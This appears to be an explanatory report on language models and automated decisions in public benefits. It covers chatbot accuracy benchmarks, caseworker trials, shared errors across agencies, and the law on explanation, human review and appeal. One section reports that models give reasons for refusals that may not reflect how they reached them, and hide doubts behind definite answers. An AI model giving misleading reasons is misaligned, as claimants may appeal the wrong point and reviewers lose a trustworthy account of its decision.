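*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions generated from British government web pages. Without examples to follow, the models declined to answer between 0% and 1.4% of the time. This is limited evidence of overconfidence, because the researchers generated each question from a page that answered it. The unevenness of the answers is more worrying. Most matched the official information well, but a minority differed from it greatly, and the scores could not be used to predict which questions the models would get wrong. The researchers gave each imaginary questioner an age, income and education but did not report results by type of person.

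Searching the web does not remove the problem. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a search tool on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.3% right. On a sample of 150 questions, it scored 77.3%, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7%. Average accuracy across the models fell from 65.6% for national services to 56.7% for local ones. The paper attributed 72.1% of failures to problems retrieving the source rather than gaps in the models' knowledge.

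A language model's mistake can be hard to notice when its answer is correct for another place. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two recent models for three Medicaid income limits in every American state and Washington, DC, without letting them search. For 25 of the 153 limits, GPT-5.6 Sol twice gave the same wrong figure, which another state currently uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. When asked for New Mexico's limit for babies, GPT gave New York's, 405% of the federal poverty level. A parent in New Mexico would see a precise and plausible number, and asking again would produce the same one. Feng used the models' lowest reasoning settings. An agency would also normally supply its own current limits, which should prevent many of these errors.

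Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) comes closest to the conversation a claimant would have. Its 459 scenarios concern SNAP, the American food benefit, and another model played the claimant. Each scenario has about seven criteria for a good answer, and policy experts checked these criteria. The table shows the average share of criteria that 12 models met in June 2026.

| | Without web search | With web search |
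|---|---|---|
| One reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Vals AI's test doesn't quite support its conclusion that the model's ability to ask follow-up questions matters far more than web search, because the simulated claimant could ask follow-up questions too. In the published sample conversation, the claimant sent a list of questions and the model asked none, so some of the gain may come from giving the model more chances to cover the criteria.

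By October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of the criteria. In the June results, models averaged 55.1% on questions about who belongs to a household and 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status, compared with 58.4% overall. These gaps are small, and the test had only 22 household questions and six on citizenship. They are also differences between topics rather than between people, since someone can ask a routine question about citizenship. A better test would give models pairs of claimants who differed only in whether their circumstances were usual.

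### GOV.UK Chat in use

The British government tested its chatbot before releasing it. The chatbot finds relevant passages on the government's website and uses a Claude model to write an answer from them. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90% in the latest. In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the team made the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

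If both percentages apply to the same questions, 1,000 questions within its scope would produce roughly

- 792 accurate answers,
- 88 inaccurate answers, and
- 120 cases with no answer.

The 120 people know they still need help, but the 88 may not. The agency's standard is strict, and many of the answers it counted as inaccurate dealt correctly with part of a question. LITRG's much smaller test of tax questions suggested lower accuracy. For instance, the chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not create a capital gains tax bill, when it can.

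When its guidance is limited, the agency would rather the chatbot give a partial answer, or none, than a misleading one, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). During the pilots, however, the chatbot could not pass anyone to an adviser who could look at their records. The woman waiting for her immigration renewal might learn that the guidance doesn't cover her, but she would have to find the right official herself.

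### Where models help people with unusual claims

A model can also find problems that a form would hide. When Propel, an American company, tested AI chat with people whose SNAP payments had not arrived, the chat helped them work out what had gone wrong and what to do next. Guarino, in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, recalls that one person switched to Haitian Creole and the model carried on in that language. This is a company's account of a trial small enough for staff to take over difficult cases, and it doesn't give an error rate. But the model could read an explanation in a person's own words, in whatever language they wrote it, which the grandmother's form could not do.

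The strongest favourable evidence comes from a randomised experiment in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for a dozen or more programmes and cannot be experts in all of them. Each answered 45 difficult questions about California's food benefit. Caseworkers without help got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher.

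The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without help got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points, to about 20%. By these figures, a chatbot that is right more than about a third of the time would improve average accuracy on such questions. Correct suggestions helped most on the hardest questions, raising accuracy from 22% to 68%.

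Caseworkers answered 75% of easy questions correctly without the chatbot, so it would have to be right about four times in five to help them. A wrong suggestion cut their accuracy on these questions by roughly two-thirds. Caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and the correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Being misled by wrong suggestions is a form of automation bias, but caseworkers also ignored many correct ones, so they would have gained from trusting a good chatbot more.

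For comparison, a real chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers correctly answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions and 76% of a smaller set that it had to answer in its own words. Nava is also developing tools to help staff spot which programmes a family could join, which could help people who would not have known to apply.

Models could also alert staff to contradictions like those Brazil's auditors found between claimants' answers and their documents or official records. A model that compared them could have flagged for an official the claim of the 11-year-old whose form said "child over 21". This use is promising, but nobody appears to have measured how many such contradictions a model would catch in real claims.

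### Reasons that may not explain the answer

When a rule-based system refuses a claim, a programmer can find the condition that failed. A language model can give reasons for a refusal, but it produces them in the same way as the rest of its text, by generating words that fit what came before. The facts it cites may not be the ones that determined its answer.

In the flour experiment, when DiSorbo, Ju and Aral told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to spend the extra cent but gave a new reason. A shopper who answered that reason would probably not have changed the result. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubts in their working but gave definite final answers, so an official who saw only the final answer would not know about the doubts. Reading the working can help, though the researchers caution that it too may misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

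This matters for appeals because people tend to argue against the reason they were given. Suppose a model refuses the grandmother because her surname differs from the boy's, but writes that the reason is her lack of a court order, though it would have accepted other carers without one. She could spend months getting an order and still be refused.

The agency can test for this by rerunning the claim with one fact changed. If the model refuses her in 18 of 20 runs, and in only 3 of 20 when she has the boy's surname, the surname's estimated effect is

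18/20 − 3/20 = 75 percentage points.

If adding a court order leaves the refusals at 18 of 20, the reason in her letter was wrong. The test can miss a cause when two facts are each enough for a refusal, because removing either one changes nothing. Somebody also has to think of testing the surname, and the agency must have kept the exact text, instructions and model version it used. A reviewer who examines the evidence afresh does not have to rely on the model's reasons.

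### The same person refused everywhere

An agency's mistake does less harm when the person can get help elsewhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of the same 10,000 eligible people. If their errors are unrelated, the expected number refused by all three is

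10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.

If they use the same model and it fails on the same people each time, the number is 1,000. Each agency has the same error rate in both cases, so none of them would see the difference in its own statistics. They would have to compare records, or somebody would have to follow individuals from one agency to the next.

Bommasani found that systems trained on the same data reliably produced more of these shared failures, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it to each task. Two agencies with different policies and instructions could therefore use one model without refusing the same people. But the study predates today's chatbots, and agencies that only give a model their rules may adapt it much less than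 those developers did.

Buying models from different companies offers only partial protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap considerably. Vals AI's results are consistent with this. The weaker models mostly struggled at the same stages of a SNAP claim as the stronger ones, but they struggled more.

Public bodies already share suppliers for other kinds of screening. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen job applicants' résumés. An applicant whom the service misjudged would have had few places left to apply, though the figure doesn't show that it wrongly rejected anyone. One advantage of sharing a model is that if somebody finds a mistake, a single correction can fix it at every agency.

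### Using a model to write rules that people can read

An agency can avoid having a model decide each claim by using it once, to help turn the policy into ordinary software. Officials can then read the software before anyone applies. For the grandmother's allowance, the relevant part might look like this:

```
if relationship is "parent" or "legal guardian": check the other conditions
if relationship is missing: ask the claimant
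if relationship is anything else: refer to an official
```

If the last line ended in "refuse" instead, an official or a charity could spot the problem and object.

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes four experiments that tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on SNAP and Medicaid policies from seven states. According to the Digital Government Hub, which published the findings, the models wrote better code when the instructions were detailed and the policy's logic was simple. Complex policies still needed outside knowledge and human checking. This is a drawback for unanticipated cases, which often depend on exceptions and combinations of rules. However, the first experiments date from 2024, and newer models are much better programmers.

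Results in other trials depend heavily on how success is measured. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid, meaning a computer could read it. That figure doesn't measure whether the code followed the law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) used a harder test, in which models had to turn tax rules and the facts of a case into a program that gave the right answer. Without examples to copy, the smaller models solved no more than a handful of cases. All the larger ones solved at least 10%, and OpenAI's o3 did better by writing programs than by answering directly.

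Writing the rules out can expose mistakes in existing software, as it did when people translated France's family benefit rules into Catala. Accounts differ on where the mistake was. *Closing the Loop* places it in the benefit agency's own system, while *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) says the Catala version matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, a separate calculator.

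The program may still need a model to read what claimants write and enter the facts, which can bring back the original problem. If the model reads the grandmother's letter and records her as a legal guardian, the program will approve her without asking anything. One safeguard is to show her the recorded facts before the program runs, so she can correct them. The model could also ask for what is missing. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a test of this, in which a system has to work out whether someone is eligible for public benefits by asking as few questions as possible.

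The code also needs testing against something other than the software it replaces. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* observes that earlier projects checked their code against an agency's own program, a calculator or other versions of the same code. If the old program doesn't account for grandparents and the new one copies the omission, comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

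## Legal rights to notice, explanation, human review and appeal

If nobody catches such an omission in testing, the people it harms may have to find it themselves. The grandmother would first need to know that the agency had refused her and why, and then reach someone with the power to change the decision. If she had already been receiving the allowance, she would also need money to live on during the dispute. Europeans can use data protection law for much of this, whether a company or a government made the decision. Americans rely more on the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, which covers only government.

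### When a refusal counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects (quoted in *A Right to a Human Decision*). Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. Organisations must also tell people that they make decisions this way.

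An organisation can use the word "solely" to argue that somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

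The SCHUFA ruling helps most when a low score nearly always leads to a refusal. Rotterdam could argue that its welfare scores weren't decisions, because it used them only to help choose whom to investigate. A resident could reply that a home visit is itself a significant effect, but the ruling doesn't settle that point. American law has a similar weakness. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. A judge must make that decision, but the score can still influence it.

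Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

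Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement are meaningful.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to the new law, says that the human must look at each case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limitations and have authority to change the outcome. Doing spot checks or having designed the software is not enough. The ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November 2026.

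Organisations often overestimate how much humans are involved in their automated decisions. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers said their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. In those cases, a rejected candidate would have had a right to human review without being told about it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead.

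The British government publishes a register of its influential algorithmic tools. By November 2025 it listed more than 100 systems, including tools for scoring Universal Credit risk and detecting welfare fraud. A claimant can learn from the register that such a tool exists, but not whether it flagged her.

The new British safeguards may not cover software that applies written rules. In the ICO's example, a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software applies that choice, so the ICO does not count the software as making a decision. An agency could describe the grandmother's form the same way, because people chose the two options and the software only applied them. The ICO's draft does count software as making a decision when it sets someone's benefit by profiling them, which means evaluating personal characteristics from data. The grandmother could therefore have fewer data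 protection rights than someone refused because of a machine-learned score, although the refusal harms her just as much.

Another part of the ICO's draft is more helpful to people in unusual situations. Where the same kind of decision can be trivial for most people but serious for a few, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can identify those few.

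### An explanation of what the system considered

An Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She relied on a different part of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

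The CJEU ruled on her case on 27 February 2025. According to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but need not hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that some of this information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

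The court also held that sending someone a complicated formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Such an explanation resembles the counterfactual explanations that researchers have proposed for credit decisions. If the engineer from India had moved to Vienna instead, a lender might satisfy the ruling with this kind of explanation without revealing that it had never considered her Indian mortgage.

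Her right to a copy of her data may be more useful here. If the mortgage is missing from the copy, she knows what to send. But this works only if she checks for missing entries, which are harder to spot than wrong ones.

British organisations must explain the particular decision, not just describe the system in general terms in a privacy notice. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) suggests that someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The regulator also recommends an audit trail of the main steps. A language model's written reasons would be a poor substitute for that trail, because they may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

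The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. Under *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for one if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits or people's creditworthiness.

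This could help a person refused by an official who relied on a score. It would be less useful to a Rotterdam resident whose score led to an investigation, because the city could say it had based the cut on the investigator's findings. The Act also does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, so Article 86 would not cover the grandmother's form.

The start date of the right in Article 86 is unclear after a 2026 amendment. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which lists no separate date for Article 86, so the Act's general start date applies.

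| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules that classify benefit and credit systems as high-risk |
| August 2030 | Obligations for existing high-risk systems used by public authorities |

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rules that make a benefit or credit system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that the right to an explanation does not cover these systems before then. A claimant could answer that lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act but not Article 86. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place, but an agency can explain a refusal without either.

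Systems already in use may have longer to comply with the EU AI Act. A lender can keep using an existing type of system without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### Keeping the benefit during the dispute

The US Supreme Court decided in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's payments. New York City had let recipients object in writing beforehand, but they could appear in person only after the payments had ended. The Court reasoned that someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while fighting the decision.

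Recipients were entitled to notice that gave reasons, a chance to speak and question witnesses, and a decision by someone who had not made the original one. The Court considered written objections inadequate because most recipients could not write effectively or get professional help. An online form with two options gives people even less opportunity to explain.

Medicaid's rules apply this principle in detail. A state must normally send notice at least ten days before it ends or reduces someone's cover. If the person appeals before the change takes effect, the state must generally continue the cover until the hearing is decided, though it may recover the cost if the person loses. These rules don't help someone like DiJuana Davis in Tennessee, whose letters went to the wrong address.

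Six years later, the Court limited the principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing, and the Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough. It weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
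- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. It also thought that medical reports left less to dispute at an in-person hearing. Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* judgment, dissented. He pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

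The Court also wrote that fair procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Suppose a hearing costs $200, a wrongful cut in benefits does $5,000 of harm, and 5% of recipients have unusual circumstances that the system's designers did not anticipate.

| | Share of recipients | Wrongful cuts prevented per 100 hearings | Harm prevented per hearing |
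|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circumstances | 95% | 1 | $50 |
| Unusual circumstances | 5% | 40 | $2,000 |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **2.95** | **$147.50** |

On average, a hearing costs more than the harm it prevents, so a court that looked only at the bottom row might not require one. For people with unusual circumstances, a hearing prevents harm worth ten times its cost. The agency could offer hearings only to them, but it would first have to identify them. Letting people request a hearing partly solves this problem, because those with something to explain are more likely to ask. Under the *Mathews* factors, a court does not have to put figures on any of this and may give great weight to a loss that is hard to value in money.

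The GDPR has no equivalent of the *Goldberg* rule. People who dispute the accuracy of their data can ask an organisation to restrict its use while it checks, but the restriction does not oblige a benefit agency to keep paying them. Other laws sometimes protect people while they wait for a decision. British immigration law, for example, extends a person's permission to stay while an application is pending.

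Continued payment also protects only people who already receive payments. A new applicant such as the grandmother gets nothing during her appeal, however strong her case.

### A reviewer with the power to say yes

*A Right to a Human Decision* describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious person examined the result. Human review can be very effective in cases like this, where the rule is sound but the information is wrong.

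The ICO's draft is meant to give reviewers what they would need to find such mistakes. They should see all the data the system used, consider any new evidence the person supplies, and have "discretion and authority to alter the decision". The organisation must respond within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

A reviewer with this authority must still follow the law on benefits. If the statute covers "the person responsible for the child", the reviewer can correct the form's narrower wording and pay the grandmother. If the statute covers only parents and legal guardians, the reviewer must refuse her again unless a hardship clause or other discretion allows an exception. British courts can intervene if officials refuse to consider using discretion the law gives them.

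American hearings have the same limit. *Goldberg* concerned recipients who said officials had got the facts wrong or misapplied the rules. Under federal Medicaid regulations, a state does not have to hold a hearing if the only issue is a change in the law that automatically affects some or all recipients. A recipient who objects that the new rule makes no sense in her case would need to challenge the rule itself.

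People rarely have a legal right to have their own circumstances considered, whatever the general rule. *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022) traces the development of this right in American criminal law. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing the death penalty were entitled to individual consideration. In 2012 it extended the principle to juveniles facing life in prison without parole. Cen notes a proposal to extend it to every serious criminal conviction, because a conviction can deprive someone of housing and work long after release. Losing a benefit can also leave someone without a home, but the Court's rulings rely on the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, so they don't cover benefit claims.

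In the United States, people's rights over companies' decisions depend heavily on the state and the type of decision. Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but federal law does not require them to have a person reconsider the decision. California's new privacy regulations cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in important decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. Companies must give notice before using such software, explain its logic on request and generally let people opt out. A company need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not apply to government agencies, so they would not help someone claiming a benefit.

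Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would give people a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal with human review. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 so they had time to revise it.

*A Right to a Human Decision* argues that disputes about human review are about when a human gets involved, since people also design the software and choose its data. The timing matters a good deal to someone in an unusual situation, because an official who sees the file before a refusal can still ask questions. After a refusal, a reviewer can help only if the person asks for a review, and most people never do.

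### Few people appeal, but many of them win

Many older Americans choose private insurance plans, called Medicare Advantage, in place of the government's own Medicare cover. These insurers often require approval before treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals and won 81.7% of the appeals, at least in part.

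It would be a mistake to conclude that 81.7% of all the refusals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor to help them. Some win because they add a missing document, which means that the original refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The error rate among all refusals is

a × s + (1 − a) × u,

where a is the share of refusals that people appeal, s is the share of appeals that succeed and u is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. (This treats every successful appeal as an error and assumes that every failed appeal was rightly refused.) The appeal figures give a and s but reveal nothing about u.

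| If this share of unappealed refusals was wrong | Then this share of all refusals was wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 27.2% |
| 50% | 53.7% |
| 100% | 97.9% |

The appeal statistics are compatible with every row. To narrow the range, an insurer or regulator would have to review a random sample of unappealed refusals as carefully as the appealed ones.

The two sides in *Mathews* had a similar argument about disability benefits. The reversal rate was 58.6% among decisions that people had appealed after an internal reconsideration, but 3.3% among all decisions. The Court observed that statistics alone rarely show whether a procedure is fair.

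A low success rate can also be misleading. In the Brazilian audit of automatic refusals, only about one in five people who applied again succeeded, although a much larger share of the refusals had depended on conflicting answers. Someone who misunderstood a question the first time may well misunderstand it again.

People with unusual circumstances could be either more or less likely than others to appeal. A grandmother who sees that a form has no option for her has an obvious complaint. A farmer whose years of work are missing from the register may assume that the computer is right. Appeal statistics rarely record this difference, so an agency could resolve its appeals well and still leave a group wrongly refused.

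Britain's new approach depends heavily on people using their rights. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the change as replacing a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". If only about one person in nine challenges a wrong decision, as with the American insurance refusals, the other eight will not benefit from safeguards that depend on a challenge.

### One appeal or everyone's record

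Suppose the same fault leads an agency to refuse 1,000 eligible people, and they appeal and win at the rates KFF found. About 117 would appeal and 96 would succeed. The other 904 would still be wrongly refused, unless the agency used the successful appeals to find them.

Robodebt shows that an agency can lose individual appeals without changing its practice. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. His rulings did not bind the government in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal by the government would have taken the question to a more public level, but it did not appeal and continued to use averages for more than two years. The people who had appealed were free of their debts, but others with equally unlawful debts had no easy way to learn about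 the rulings.

Australia has since changed some of this. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it has a special panel for cases of wider importance. The government also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that looks for problems across the whole system, as the Royal Commission had recommended. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs, and what personal information those programs use. This rule does not require an individual notice with each decision. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a broader legal framework for automated government decisions in late 2024.

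An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about public bodies for free, which helps people who can't afford a lawyer. Ombudsmen can also look beyond one person's file, and several separate complaints may reveal a pattern. But they usually make recommendations rather than binding orders, and they depend on what agencies tell them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not stop the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that government departments had misled the Ombudsman's office.

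A class action can force an agency to disclose how its system works, and the outcome can bind the agency towards everyone in the group. However, it takes years and needs lawyers willing to bring it. The members must share a common problem, but that problem can be a fault in the system, so someone whose circumstances are unique may still be able to join. The Tennessee plaintiffs had different disabilities and family histories, but they could sue together because the state had failed in the same way to check whether each qualified under another category. The EU also lets approved organisations, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of many people over breaches of the GDPR.

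The agency is often best placed to find everyone affected, because it holds the records. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion in total. Many were married women or widows who had not received an increase they were due, and they had little reason to suspect an error. The audit office blamed complicated rules, old computer systems and heavy reliance on manual work. The department searched its records for the underpaid pensioners instead of waiting for them to appeal.

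A search like this can find only people whose records contain the relevant fact. The department could look for widows because it knew whose husbands had died. The agency that refused the grandmother could not search for other grandparents raising children, because its form gave them no way to say so. It could still write to everyone who abandoned the form at the relationship question or was refused because of their answer, and ask who was looking after the child.

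The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to notify others that received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This can stop an error in one person's data from spreading, but the rule does not require the organisation to look for the same error in other people's data. The ICO's draft comes closer to this by advising organisations to monitor what happens when humans review automated decisions, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.
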